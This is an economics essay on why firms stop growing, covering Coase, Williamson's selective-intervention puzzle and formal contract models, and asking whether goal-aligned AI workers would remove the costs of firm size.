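# Why firms stop growing, and whether a workforce of goal-aligned AIs would remove the limits

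## Why one firm does not produce everything

A firm is an organisation in which people work under the direction of an owner or manager instead of negotiating each task separately. Since the 1930s, economists have argued about why firms exist in an economy that markets could coordinate, and about what stops firms from growing. The limit on growth has proved harder to explain. No company has absorbed the economy, yet a large company could apparently buy every smaller one, let each run as before, and intervene only where that helps. The combined company should then never do worse than the separate companies did.

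Many of the explanations rest on employees' private aims. People want promotion, protect their departments, and work less hard for a salary than they would for their own business. These explanations now have practical importance because a company might one day staff itself with goal-aligned AI workers, whose only aim is to meet the organisation's objective, though they may differ in what they know and believe. How far such a company could grow depends on how much of the disadvantage of size comes from private aims.

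### Coase's question

The modern discussion begins with Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Economists of his day described an economy that "works itself", in which labour and machinery move to wherever they earn more without anyone ordering the move. Coase noticed that this description fails inside a company, where a workman changes departments because a manager tells him to, whatever has happened to relative prices. Borrowing a phrase from the economist D. H. Robertson, Coase called firms "islands of conscious power" in an ocean of unconscious cooperation. If prices can coordinate production, the existence of firms needs explaining.

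In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalled that Lenin had promised to run the Russian economy as one big factory and that many Western economists thought this impossible. Yet managers in the West also ran factories by planning, and some of those factories were extremely large.

His answer, which he had worked out by the age of twenty-one, was that using the price mechanism has costs. Somebody has to find out the relevant prices, negotiate, and draw up a contract for each exchange. His Nobel lecture adds inspections and the settling of disputes. Economists now call these transaction costs. A firm avoids some of them because an employee signs one contract, agreeing to obey directions within certain limits in return for a wage, instead of contracting separately with every colleague he works with.

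That contract deliberately leaves most things open. Someone who buys a service for years ahead cannot foresee exactly what he will want, so he fixes the limits now and chooses the details later. Such a contract is called incomplete because it cannot specify in advance what the parties must do in every circumstance. *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle* (Crémer, 2010) recounts how Herbert Simon made the point formally in 1951. A complete employment contract, he argued, would have to list the employee's tasks in every foreseeable situation, with a formula for the pay in each, and nobody can write one. Coase thought the difficulty was greater for labour than for goods, since a buyer of goods can usually state the main items beforehand.

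### Where growth stops

On this account, a firm grows when it takes over a transaction that could have gone through the market, and shrinks when it gives one up. Coase asked why, if organising transactions within a firm saves costs, any market remains, and "why is not all production carried on by one big firm?"

He answered with a rule about the next transaction. A firm will take it on as long as organising it inside costs less than buying on the open market, and less than another firm would spend on organising it. Growth stops when the inside cost has risen to meet the cheaper of those alternatives. The rule yields a limit only if the inside cost does rise, and Coase offered three reasons why it might:

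- Each additional transaction may cost more to organise than the last.
- The entrepreneur may make more mistakes, and fail to put labour and materials where they are worth most.
- Inputs may become dearer, because a small firm has attractions that a large one lacks. A footnote gives the common example: men would rather head a small independent business than a department of a big one, so the big one has to pay more for the same ability.

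Coase said that the rising organising costs and the mistakes in using resources corresponded to what economists called "diminishing returns to management", but he could not tell whether these or higher input prices had the larger effect. The distinction matters a lot for a workforce of goal-aligned AIs. Input prices rise partly because workers want extra pay for losing their independence, and a worker that didn't value independence would not ask for it. But an overstretched entrepreneur could misallocate resources even if the staff were perfectly loyal.

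The limit on a firm's size has to come from the costs of managing or from the price of inputs. Economists often supposed that a firm stops growing when producing more of its product becomes too expensive, but Coase replied that it can start making a different product. The fact that markets handle some exchanges more cheaply than any manager could doesn't explain the limit either, because a single firm might still own everything outside those exchanges. Coase expected managing to become harder as transactions spread out in space, as they grew less alike, and as prices became more likely to change. A growing firm tends to face both more distance and more variety, since whatever it adds will probably be somewhere else or of another kind.

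In one apparent exception, two firms can be better off separate even though either could organise the sale between them for less than it costs on the market. Suppose A buys a product from B, which runs several stages of production. A can eliminate the sale only by taking over all of those stages. If the sale costs 5 a year in haggling and paperwork, but A would run B's operations at a cost 8 higher than B does, the firms should not merge. This conclusion holds as long as A has to run B's operations, an assumption that was challenged half a century later.

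Technology shifts the boundary between firms and markets. Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to enlarge firms by reducing the cost of organising at a distance, and he expected any improvement in managerial technique to enlarge them too. But he added in a footnote that most inventions also change the cost of using markets. If the telephone reduces that cost more than it reduces the cost of management, firms will shrink.

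Recent papers on AI discuss both of the effects described in that footnote. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI agents may shrink the efficient firm if they make it cheaper to discover prices, negotiate and enforce agreements. It expects the change to be uneven, because the expense of switching core data systems will keep some activities together. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers whether AI agents might instead cut coordination costs so far that one firm could compete in a vast range of markets, copying an improvement in one agent to all the others. Both effects are plausible. Under Coase's rule, the outcome depends on whether AI cuts the cost of using the market by more than the cost of coordinating within the firm, and the rule gives no reason to expect either result.

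### Assets that tie two parties together

Coase's rule is hard to use without knowing which transactions are expensive to leave to the market. The most successful answer concerns asset specificity, the degree to which an asset loses value outside a particular business relationship. Crémer teaches it with an example from a 1978 paper by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian. An oil well in the desert sends its oil through a pipeline to a refinery, and none of the three is much use without the others. If the well is on the coast and a ship carries the oil instead, the ship can load elsewhere and the well can sell to another refinery.

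The owners in the desert are therefore stuck with each other, and because their contract is incomplete, they will eventually have to bargain over something it does not cover. Each can then threaten to hold out for better terms. Common ownership replaces this bargaining with an instruction. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, distinguishes at least four sources of such dependence: location, specialised equipment, skills people have built up in one firm, and capacity a supplier has installed for one customer.

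The evidence for this part of the theory is good. *Economic governance*, the Nobel Prize's public summary of the work that won Oliver Williamson and Elinor Ostrom the 2009 economics prize, cites a study of coal-burning power plants. Plants beside a coal mine were about six times more likely than the others to be fully integrated with their supplier.

Asset specificity explains a good deal about why firms merge. It leaves open why they ever stop.

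### The merger argument

Williamson turned that gap into a puzzle by asking what a large firm could possibly do worse than a collection of small ones. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, his Nobel lecture, gives the argument in its shortest form. It runs like this:

1. One firm buys another.
2. The new owner tells both managements to carry on exactly as before, so that the pair earns what it earned when separate.
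3. The owner overrides them only when coordination brings a net gain. This policy is selective intervention.
4. The merged firm therefore never does worse than the two separate firms, and sometimes does better.
5. The same reasoning applies to the next purchase, and the one after that, until a single firm produces everything.

Let V be what the two firms earn apart, and let g be the net gain, possibly negative, from intervening on a given occasion. An owner who intervenes only when g is positive earns V plus the average of max(g, 0), a total that cannot fall below V. The gains can be small. Crémer imagines an owner who tells the managers to "act as you would if you were separate firms" and then has them share a stationery supplier or a parking lot.

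The argument applies to competitors, suppliers and unrelated businesses, and it undermines several older explanations. Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that uncertainty limits what one person can manage. Williamson replies that a merger adds no uncertainty to the world, and that decisions can stay at whatever level handles them best. He is equally critical of his own earlier theory of control loss, in which some of what top managers intend is lost as instructions and reports pass through layers of management. That theory assumes a firm run entirely from the top, which selective intervention does not require. Likewise, Coase's A need not run B's operations.

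Economies of scale do not explain the limit on firm size either. A specialised supplier that serves many customers cheaply can go on serving them after one customer buys it. Williamson concedes that the customer's rivals may hesitate to order from a supplier their competitor owns, but notes that merging all the firms would remove this problem too.

### Divisions and transfer prices

Large companies already practise something close to selective intervention. In the 1920s Du Pont and General Motors developed the multidivisional firm, in which a head office oversees semi-independent divisions. Each division runs a product, a brand or a region and reports its own results. The head office sets strategy, checks performance and moves capital to the divisions that use it best. Previously, one sales department and one production department had served the whole company, and growth had overwhelmed senior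 managers with daily coordination.

When one division of a firm supplies another, as often happens, the price the buying division pays is called a transfer price. It is less like a market price than it seems. Crémer notes that firms use transfer prices to measure how well units perform, but that the units are not free to trade at them. The firm can copy the market price if outsiders sell the same product, but somebody inside the firm has to choose the price when the assets are specific to the relationship between the divisions.

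So a head office can leave its units partly alone, and firms that do so have grown very large. But the merger argument works only if a division behaves in every respect as though it still had its own owner.

### Where the argument might break

Williamson did not believe the conclusion, and neither does anyone else in this literature. The disagreement is over which premise to give up.

Some economists deny that the units can carry on as before. An owner-manager keeps most of what extra effort earns, and Williamson's own answer is that selling the business removes this incentive. Coase's point about managers who dislike working for a big company also fits here, because the same people now want more money for the same jobs.

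Others doubt that the owner will hold back. In *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, Klein (2010) interprets Williamson as saying that senior managers cannot credibly commit to intervening in junior managers' work only when doing so would bring joint gains. This is a commitment problem, meaning that they cannot make the promise believable because breaking it will later be attractive. Crémer finds the same problem in all the formal solutions he reviews. In each, the owner can still act after signing the contract, and cannot promise to behave as an outsider would.

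A third premise is that head office can recognise a gain. Klein mentions Kenneth Arrow's work on information inside firms, but prefers Ludwig von Mises's economic calculation argument that planners without market prices cannot work out which uses of resources are profitable. Ignorance alone does not make a merger harmful, because a head office that cannot tell good interventions from bad can refrain from all of them and still earn V. Limited knowledge caps the benefit of merging, but causes harm only in combination with something else, such as a head office that meddles anyway. This reply does not answer Mises's argument at the end of the sequence, when only one firm remains and its acquisitions have eliminated the markets whose prices its divisions relied on.

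If workers had no aims of their own, some of these explanations would weaken more than others. A manager who never worked for the profits has no less reason to work when someone else collects them. The effect on broken promises is less clear. Crémer points out that a benevolent owner would not be enough to resolve the puzzle, since even a well-meaning owner may later act in a way that weakens effort now. But in his example model, employees work hard partly to prove their ability, which is itself a private aim. The problem of missing information does not arise from anyone's motives.

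Williamson separates problems of information from problems of opportunism in a passage on team theory, the study of decisions by people who share one objective but hold different information. If managers had identical preferences, he writes, the only problem of organisation would be how to divide up the enterprise so that it processes information efficiently. Opportunism adds the need for incentives, audits, reviews of decisions and ways to settle disputes. The question for each known disadvantage of size is therefore whether it arises because employees have their own aims or would also limit a workforce that shared one aim.

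## Williamson on incentives that do not survive a merger

Williamson looks for the weak point in the merger argument by writing out the terms of an imaginary merger and following them through. A manufacturer buys a supplier from the man who both owns and runs it. They agree on four terms:

1. The manufacturer pays a fixed price for the supplier's machinery and other assets.
2. A formula sets the transfer price that the supplier, now a division of the larger firm, will receive for its product.
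3. The former owner stays on as manager and keeps the division's net revenue: its sales, less operating costs, charges for the upkeep and depreciation of the machinery, and other expenses such as research.
4. The division carries on as before, except that it accepts any change the manufacturer orders for their joint benefit. A manager who refuses loses his job.

Term 3 is a high-powered incentive, which lets a person keep most of the gain he creates, as an owner does. Term 4 is selective intervention, backed by a threat of dismissal. The threat works only because the valuable assets are machines, which another manager could run. If the supplier's value lay in its staff's special skills, the staff could bargain after the sale just as they did before, and the manufacturer would gain nothing by owning the machines.

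If the four terms held, the merged firm would keep the incentives of an owner-run business and adapt to new circumstances without haggling. But Williamson argues that the third term lets each side cheat the other.

### Machines that belong to someone else

While he owned the business, the manager bore the cost of worn-out machinery. Now he has the money from the sale, and his income depends on this year's net revenue. Suppose an overhaul costs 10 now and prevents 30 of repairs after he has left. An owner would pay for it, but the manager skips it and keeps the 10. He can also save on labour by running the machines harder. The depreciation charge in term 3 ought to make him pay for the damage, but that works only if somebody can measure the wear.

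The new owner can set maintenance rules and send inspectors, but this costs money that nobody had to spend when the supplier was independent. Concern for his reputation may also restrain the manager, although Williamson points out that some managers will disregard their reputations if the gains are large enough and nobody can recover the money.

New England manufacturers tried something similar around 1900, in a system called inside contracting. The company provided floor space, machinery and raw material, and sold the finished product. Contractors working inside the factory hired their own workers and received a negotiated price per piece. The contractors neglected the company's equipment, and they preferred inventions that saved labour, which they paid for, to inventions that saved material, which the company supplied. They also held back improvements until they had settled the terms of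 their next contract. Williamson presumes that these problems help explain why the system died out.

### A profit the owner can shrink

The manager also has reason to worry. He may have accepted a low price for his business because the manufacturer promised him a good income afterwards. Once the sale is complete, the manufacturer can dismiss him, so he asks for a guarantee of employment. The guarantee doesn't help much, because the manufacturer can leave him in his job and still reduce the net revenue he is supposed to keep.

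After the merger, the manufacturer can reduce the division's profit by cutting the transfer price. The original price formula cannot cover every future circumstance, so someone who now works for the manufacturer has to revise it. An independent supplier offered a bad price can threaten to withdraw his specialised machines and use them elsewhere, but the division's manager cannot, because he no longer owns the machines. The manufacturer can also charge more of the firm's costs to the division, since no market shows how much of head office's expenses a division should bear.

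A sensible seller therefore ignores the promised income and demands the full value of his business up front. That payment protects his wealth but gives him no more reason to work hard after the sale, because he still expects to lose much of whatever he earns for the division.

An honest owner would not entirely solve this. Williamson notes that if it is very hard to prove that nobody has manipulated the accounts, managers will keep suspecting manipulation and put in less effort, even if they are wrong.

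### Sharing out a success

Innovation strains the arrangement further. Suppose the manufacturer suggests a new process and the supplier spends heavily on research to make it work. An independent supplier keeps the gain if the research succeeds, bears the loss if it fails, and can turn away a customer who asks for a "fair share" of the profits.

A request to share the gain is harder to refuse within one firm. The buying division did contribute the idea, head office has the power to adjust the split, and a large gap in pay between two divisions causes resentment. So head office divides the gain between them. When a project fails, it also divides the loss, since the supply division took on the work at its colleagues' request. Managers foresee both adjustments and put less into the next project.

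Williamson quotes an example from the economist Branko Horvat about a socialist enterprise whose computer centre could not cover its costs. The enterprise promised the centre's staff a share of any improvement on previous years, and results improved enormously under an exceptionally capable new manager. The enterprise's council then declared the scheme inapplicable and distributed the surplus as it saw fit, explaining that it had not known the centre could do so well. The centre went back to making losses. The council acted as it did because it could not accept that one group should earn more than the others, and greed had little to do with it. This is only an anecdote.

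Large American companies rewarded employees for ideas on a modest scale. According to a 1984 newspaper report that Williamson reprints, Eastman Kodak paid $3.6 million in a year for suggestions that the company estimated had saved $16 million. Employees received a little over a fifth of the saving.

### What a doubted promise costs

A small model illustrates how such a reduced share affects effort. A manager chooses how much effort, e, to put into cutting costs. The effort saves the firm e and costs the manager e²/2, so each additional unit is harder than the last. The surplus is the saving minus the cost of the effort, or e − e²/2.

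A manager who expects to keep a share s of the saving chooses his effort e to maximise s × e − e²/2. He stops at e = s, where one more unit of effort would cost him as much as it earned him.

| Manager | Effort | Saving | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole saving | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expects to keep 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Values the firm's gain as his own, whatever his share | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

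Even if his contract promises him everything, the manager in the middle row bases his effort on what he expects to keep after head office adjusts the transfer price and reallocates costs. His doubts reduce the surplus by 0.18, so the merger is worthwhile only if the gains from intervening average more than 0.18, whereas any positive average gain is enough with the manager in the bottom row.

That last manager also takes the cost of his effort into account. If he ignored it, he would keep working even when further savings were worth less than the effort they took. For a goal-aligned AI worker, e²/2 would stand for computing time and any other resources the work uses.

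Williamson argues that in practice firms give up on term 3. They pay the manager a salary, a low-powered incentive, and review his decisions and audit his accounts. A salaried manager gains nothing by wearing out the machines and has less reason to resist when head office changes the plan. But a fixed salary corresponds to s = 0, and in the model he then makes no effort. The firm has to get effort out of him in some other way, such as supervision or the hope of promotion.

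Williamson thinks a merger is worth the loss of the owner's drive when buyer and supplier depend heavily on each other, because smooth adaptation then matters a lot. When the equipment is ordinary and either side could easily find another partner, the firms lose that drive and gain almost nothing in return.

The firm does have an advantage in auditing. Employees of an outside supplier tend to unite against a customer's auditors, because every disallowed cost threatens their company. Inside a firm, innocent employees may suffer along with the guilty when a division's costs get out of control, so they have a reason to tell the auditors what they know. Nineteenth-century railroads had trouble auditing one another. Members of their alliances misreported the weight of freight and the distance it travelled, and mergers eventually replaced the alliances.

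### Suppliers that already had salaried managers

The argument so far applies only if the supplier was run by its owner. Many companies instead have scattered shareholders and salaried managers. Buying one of those destroys no owner-manager's incentive, so the argument leaves the puzzle unsolved for such companies. Williamson concedes this. His first case shows the harm done by separating ownership from management, which a company can do without merging.

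Williamson suggests several ways a merger could still weaken incentives. Shareholders usually step in when a company's overall results are bad, so after a merger they may overlook a weak division if the rest of the company does well. Salaries tend to follow reported profits with a delay, so whoever controls the accounts still affects pay. Promotion may also change, because an independent supplier promotes people who bargain well with its customers, whereas a division of a larger firm is more likely to promote people who get along with colleagues elsewhere in the firm. To prevent this, head office could announce that the supplier's managers are ineligible for jobs at the centre, but they might not believe it, or might resent it. A merger may also improve incentives by giving new prospects to managers who had none.

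Williamson admits that these effects are more speculative than those in his first case and probably weaker, so he adds some costs of bureaucracy, which he expects to grow when a firm brings more activities inside.

One problem Williamson describes is a propensity to manage. Some managers intervene because they sincerely believe they can handle complicated problems, though events repeatedly prove them wrong. Others want hands-on control so they can direct resources toward their own aims. Economists now treat much of this manoeuvring as influence costs.

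Firms are also more forgiving than markets. A customer can drop the supplier of an ordinary product at the first sign of failure, but a firm will hold an inquiry and consider a second chance. This is partly sensible, because a firm is better placed to tell bad luck from bad work. But a supplier that must absorb an unexpected cost itself will make extraordinary efforts to avoid it, while a division with a good explanation can negotiate. Fairness also makes it harder for a firm to be strict, because people put a lost contract down to luck but see a dismissal as a judgement of merit and expect strong evidence for it. A firm can't easily be patient with employees it would struggle to replace and ruthless with the rest. Some employees take advantage of this leniency by doing the minimum.

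Finally, managers trade favours, a practice Williamson calls logrolling. Divisions accommodate each other more than the merits justify, and firms keep buying from their own plants for too long. Each time a machine wears out, replacing it can look cheaper than buying from an outside supplier, because the rest of the plant is already there, and nobody asks whether the plant as a whole should continue. Its managers are unlikely to raise the question, because even if they are guaranteed employment, they could still lose their status.

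The evidence in the chapter is thin. Williamson calls his six examples "merely suggestive". In one, the conglomerate Tenneco lost many of Houston Oil's managers and explorers soon after buying the company. He adds that firms are reluctant to publicise strains that look like failures of management.

### Is it the intervention that costs?

Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, objects that much of this has little to do with intervention. Neglected machines and manipulated accounts show that integration is costly, but the manager would neglect the machines even if head office never gave him an order. So this problem counts against an earlier step of the merger argument, the claim that two firms under one owner can earn at least what they earned apart.

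Foss accepts that other items on Williamson's list concern intervention more directly. Owners promise to set transfer prices responsibly, to reward innovation in full and to leave promotion prospects alone, and an intervention can do harm by breaking one of these promises. Restricting head office's powers might make the promises believable, but it would not help ensure that the machines are oiled.

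Foss also thinks that Williamson and his followers overrate courts. They often write as though promises within firms are unreliable, because top management can always take back authority it has delegated, while courts enforce contracts between companies well, apart from the occasional hold-up. Foss suggests, without offering data, that where the legal system is weak, promises may be more reliable within firms than in markets, and that vertical integration should therefore be common in such countries.

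The criticism is partly fair. In his preface, Williamson rejects the view that courts settle disputes cheaply and holds that businesses mostly govern their contracts themselves. In his story, the independent supplier's main protection is that he can withdraw his machines without a judge having to interpret a contract. But the supplier still needs a legal system that protects his ownership of the machines, so the advantage of staying separate should be smaller where property is insecure.

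Foss's later essay *More on Selective Intervention* restates the usual view that managers cannot credibly promise restraint, then describes research that complicates it. Foss, Phillip Nell, Torben Pedersen and Michael Glock twice surveyed 528 units within 48 functions, such as IT and human resources, at a European financial services company. Where people thought headquarters intervened often across a function, that function's units were better at putting strategy into practice. The researchers argue that people learn what headquarters wants from frequent, visible intervention and have to guess when intervention is rare.

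The study covers one company, and it measures how well units carried out the strategy rather than how much profit they made. An IT department has no owner's profit for headquarters to take away. The study still counts against the idea that employees always experience intervention as a broken promise.

### Simon's reply

Herbert Simon rejected the picture of employees that these arguments rely on. In *Organizations and Markets*, Simon (1991) says that theories of the firm based only on opportunism, transaction costs and similar concepts are seriously incomplete because they leave out authority, coordination and identification (people's tendency to adopt their organisation's aims as their own). He argues that large organisations are often highly effective even though the profit motive reaches them only indirectly. In the model above, a salaried manager (s = 0) does nothing unless somebody makes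 him, but many real salaried managers work hard.

Simon, in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism*, suggests that people might be this way because they are docile, meaning ready to learn from others and accept their guidance. Docile people do better on the whole, because nobody can work everything out alone. But they cannot check every piece of guidance, so they will accept some that benefits the group at their own expense.

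Organisations can also encourage workers to identify with them. *Identity and the Economics of Organizations* (Akerlof and Kranton, 2005) opens with the first day at the West Point military academy, where new cadets give up their clothes, have their hair cut off, put on a uniform and repeat a salute until they get it exactly right. In the paper's economic model, workers who identify with the organisation work hard even when their pay varies little.

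Even partial identification with the firm can matter. If the manager who expects to keep 40% cares half as much about the 60% that goes to the firm as about his own money, he acts as if his share were 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The surplus rises from 0.32 to 0.455, which recovers three-quarters of the surplus lost because of his doubts.

Simon's point weakens Williamson's explanation, but it also makes it harder to explain why firms stop growing. If employees readily adopt the aims of whatever organisation they join, a firm should be able to grow further than Williamson thinks. *The Firm as a Socialization Device* (2010) offers a middle position in which markets are better at providing incentives and firms are better at social motivation. Markets therefore suit work that is easy to measure, and firms have the advantage where incentives are costly or ineffective.

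What people identify with also matters. A manager devoted to the company he used to run may fight head office on that company's behalf, believing he is right, and his loyalty would then add to the cost of the merger. To avoid this, a goal-aligned AI worker would have to care about the organisation as a whole.

### Which costs need a self-interested manager

Most of Williamson's costs depend on managers wanting something for themselves, but a few do not.

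| Cost | Does it need a self-interested manager? |
|---|---|
| Overworked and neglected machines | Yes. The manager gains by leaving the damage to the firm. |
| Profit squeezed through transfer prices and cost accounting | Yes. The squeeze reduces effort only if the manager works for the profit. |
| Innovation rewards shared out afterwards | Yes, for the loss of effort. Head office may still misjudge which division deserved the credit. |
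| Weaker oversight of each division | Partly. Oversight matters less when nobody shirks, but combined results can also hide honest mistakes. |
| Promotion by politics | Mostly. Without ambition there is little to campaign for, though the firm can still choose the wrong person. |
| Urge to manage | Only where managers seek control for private ends. Overconfidence needs no selfish motive. |
| Forgiveness of failure | Mostly. Selfish employees exploit it, but concern for fairness and dignity creates it. |
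| Trading favours and keeping failing plants | Mostly. Managers protect their positions, but replacing one machine at a time can also be an honest error. |

Self-interested people at the top of a firm could still cause problems even if its workers were goal-aligned AIs. For instance, an owner might falsify a division's accounts to deceive investors. This would not make the division's manager work less, but it could mislead colleagues who relied on the accounts.

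Loyal workers would also do little to improve relations between separate companies, because an AI that wanted only its own company to prosper might bargain as hard with an outside supplier as any human owner would. Mergers would therefore still save the cost of haggling, while the main costs of merging that Williamson identifies would shrink. On his theory, firms staffed this way should grow larger. If the AIs at both companies shared a single aim, they would haggle less, and the companies would have less reason to merge.

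Klein (2006), in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, adds a cost that comes from customers, who may doubt that a parent company will leave a small brand alone. Molson Coors tried hard to hide that it made Blue Moon, a beer for drinkers who like small breweries. Those drinkers may have expected interference, or they may simply have disliked big brewers. Loyal staff would not have changed their minds in either case.

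Economists disagree about how much of the theory should rest on opportunism, meaning self-interest pursued by deceit or broken promises. Williamson's earlier paper, *Antitrust Enforcement and the Modern Corporation* (1972), traced the limits of firms mainly to bounded rationality, people's limited ability to absorb and reason about information, and to their greater trust in the objectivity of markets. Foss and Libby Weber later proposed giving bounded rationality more weight again, including the biases that psychologists study. Lumineau and Verbeke (2016) disagree with parts of that proposal but also want opportunism to be less central.

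The more the costs of size come from errors of judgement, the less a goal-aligned workforce would save. Suppose a well-meaning head office intervenes ten times, expecting to gain 1 each time. If it is right four times and loses 1 on each of the other six, the firm ends up 2 worse off than if it had left its divisions alone. Williamson borrows a remedy from Odysseus, who told his crew to bind him to the mast because he knew he could not resist the Sirens. A firm that knows it will meddle can refuse a merger if its supporters can show only small gains.

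## Formal models of what an owner cannot promise

To put Williamson's verbal argument into mathematics, economists had to specify what the owner does and when. In the standard contract theory of the 1970s, the owner only offered a contract. The employee then decided how hard to work, and payment followed automatically. The merger argument cannot fail in such a theory, because if the owner of a merged firm offers the supplier's manager the same terms an outside buyer would have offered, the manager faces the same rewards and behaves the same way.

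The formal solutions that Crémer reviews all drop this assumption. After signing, the owner sets prices, keeps accounts and decides whom to retain, each time doing what suits him then. After a merger, his powers or interests differ from those of an outside buyer, so copying the old contract does not reproduce the old result.

Crémer says he first understood the issue from a 1997 model by Fahad Khalil, in which a contract gives the owner the right to audit but cannot make him use it. Audits cost money, and an owner who expects honest reports would rather skip them. The contract therefore has to give the owner incentives too, so that he will audit.

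The puzzle also arises in reverse. Two firms that would gain from merging could instead sign a contract to behave as if they had merged, which seems to show that mergers are never worthwhile. Crémer again answers that the parties keep acting after they sign, and separate owners will not act as one owner would.

### Who decides what the contract left out

Grossman and Hart (1986) built the first of these models in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. They define ownership as the right to make every decision about an asset that no contract has given to somebody else. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, and the book then sells unexpectedly well. The contract does not mention a second print run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to do one. A printer who owns the press can charge a good price for agreeing, but one who runs a press owned by the publisher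 has much less to bargain with.

The model has two managers, each of whom keeps the whole benefit of the firm he runs. It has three steps:

1. The managers agree who will own which assets. Their contract can settle nothing else except a payment between them, because future decisions are too complicated to describe and neither manager could prove his efforts or benefits in court.
2. Each manager makes investments that pay off within this particular relationship.
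3. Circumstances become clear. Each owner may now use his assets as he likes, but the managers can also bargain over their use, and they split any gain from agreement equally.

The harm occurs at the second step, when each manager invests knowing that his share will depend on how he would fare if the talks failed. The bargaining at the third step does no harm, because it costs nothing and always leads to the best use of the assets.

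In an example with invented numbers, two managers, a buyer and a supplier, each choose an investment a, which costs a²/2. If they cooperate at the third step, each unit of investment earns 8 for the manager who made it. If they have separate firms and each uses his own assets to suit himself, each unit earns 4. If one of them owns everything and uses it to suit himself, his own units earn 10 and the other manager's earn nothing.

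Suppose the buyer has taken over the supplier. An extra unit of investment by the supplier's manager earns nothing if the talks fail and 8 if they succeed, but the buyer takes half of that gain. The manager therefore expects 4 from each unit and stops at a = 4, where another unit would cost him as much as it earned. If he ran an independent supplier, he would get 4 from each unit even without an agreement, plus half of the further 4 that an agreement adds, so he would invest 6. The same calculation gives 6 for an independent buyer and 9 for a buyer who owns both firms.

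| Ownership | Buyer's investment | Supplier's investment | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Buyer owns both | 9 | 4 | 55.5 |
| Supplier owns both | 4 | 9 | 55.5 |
| Best possible | 8 | 8 | 64 |

The merger costs 4.5, although the two managers always end up cooperating. The supplier's side invests far too little and the buyer slightly too much.

The buyer cannot avoid this loss by promising selective intervention. Grossman and Hart point out that ownership consists of the powers nobody could list in advance, so no enforceable promise can specify them. In their model, the firms do better merged when one side's investment matters much more than the other's, and better apart when both matter.

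They apply the theory to American insurance, where either the company or the sales agent may own the list of clients. An agent who gives good service makes clients more likely to renew, and he earns commission on the renewals. If the company owns the list, it can ruin his investment by raising prices or cutting service in his region, because he cannot take his clients elsewhere. Ownership should matter less in life insurance, where customers rarely switch. Agents who owned their lists generated about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, but only about 12% in life insurance.

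This fits the theory, but the evidence comes from one industry, and Grossman and Hart admit that they interpret their model loosely when they apply it. Riordan (2007), in *Vertical Integration*, observes that the theory's predictions depend sensitively on what managers can invest in, which makes them hard to test.

### An owner who controls the accounts

Michael Riordan had earlier objected to the definition of ownership. In a 1990 chapter that Crémer summarises, he argued that a merger gives the buyer control over the supplier's internal management systems, and that this control matters more than who owns the machines. If a company leases a specialised machine to an independent supplier, Grossman and Hart would call the two firms integrated because the company owns the machine, but Riordan would not, because the supplier still runs its own business.

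The two theories also differ on whether a merger gives the owner new information. Grossman and Hart assume it doesn't, since a customer could contract for any audit that an owner could order. Riordan assumes that an owner learns more about the supplier than a customer would.

In Riordan's very simple model, an owner promises a manager a large reward for exceptional performance, and the manager decides how much to put into the work. The owner, who controls the accounts, then produces the figures that determine the reward, and he manipulates them whenever he owes the manager anything. The manager foresees this and ignores the promise. An outside buyer could make the same promise and be believed, because he has no access to the supplier's books.

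This turns Williamson's point about manipulated accounts into a trade-off. The owner gets better information about the business, but incentives are weaker. The model is crude, since few real owners would cheat every time, and Riordan himself later said that how a merger changes what the owner knows is an open question.

### The owner who knows too much

*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) proposes a model in which nobody cheats. An owner employs a manager without knowing the manager's ability, and they may work together for two periods. In the first period, ability and effort both make a good result more likely. The owner then decides whether to keep the manager for the second.

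A buyer who knows little about his supplier judges him by results and drops him after a bad one. An owner with better information may discover that an able manager was unlucky, and will then want to keep him. A manager who expects this has less reason to work hard to avoid a bad result. Making it easier to learn about an employee's performance can therefore leave the owner worse off.

A simplified version makes this easier to see. An able manager gets a good result with probability e. The effort this takes lowers his utility by e²/2, and keeping the job raises it by W. After a bad result, the owner keeps him only if the owner discovers his ability, which happens with probability m. His chance of keeping the job is therefore e + (1 − e)m, which rises with e at a rate of 1 − m, so he chooses e = (1 − m)W. If W is 0.8, he chooses an e of 0.8 when the owner never discovers his ability, but only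 0.2 when the owner discovers it three times out of four.

The model shows how the forgiveness that Williamson noticed inside firms can weaken effort. *Vertical Integration* (Crémer, 2025), a guide for managers written in French in 1995 and later translated, suggests that a division manager who expects a second chance is more likely to give in to staff demands or indulge a taste for technical experiments than to become lazy.

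Crémer uses this model to argue that a benevolent owner does not solve the puzzle. In the model, the owner takes nothing from the manager. Keeping an able but unlucky manager benefits them both, and any change to the contract needs the manager's consent. A perfectly kind owner would also keep the manager, and effort would still fall because everyone could predict that decision.

Crémer finds the same thing in industries where a state-owned firm competes with private ones. If the state firm cannot commit in advance to how much it will produce, the public can be worse off than with private firms alone, even when the state firm pursues only the public good.

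One remedy is to limit what the owner can monitor. *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) identifies conditions in which this makes an owner and a manager better off when they may later renegotiate. Selling a division to its manager has a similar effect, since the former owner can no longer monitor it.

### A boss who may overrule

The problem can also arise without a merger or a bonus, when a boss and a subordinate must choose a project. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies this situation and distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows nothing about the projects may have to approve whatever a well-informed subordinate recommends.

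At the start, all the projects look alike to both of them, and some are bad enough that neither would choose one blindly. Each then investigates. The subordinate has probability e of learning what every project is worth, and the boss has probability E. The boss picks her own favourite if she is informed, and otherwise accepts the subordinate's recommendation, if he has one. The subordinate gets a private benefit b from his own favourite and, on average, only a fraction of b from hers.

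The subordinate's investigation changes the outcome only when the boss has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. He therefore investigates until the extra effort per unit of added chance of success equals (1 − E)b. The more thoroughly the boss investigates, the less initiative the subordinate shows. She might like to promise not to overrule him, but once she knows which project she prefers, she has no reason to keep that promise.

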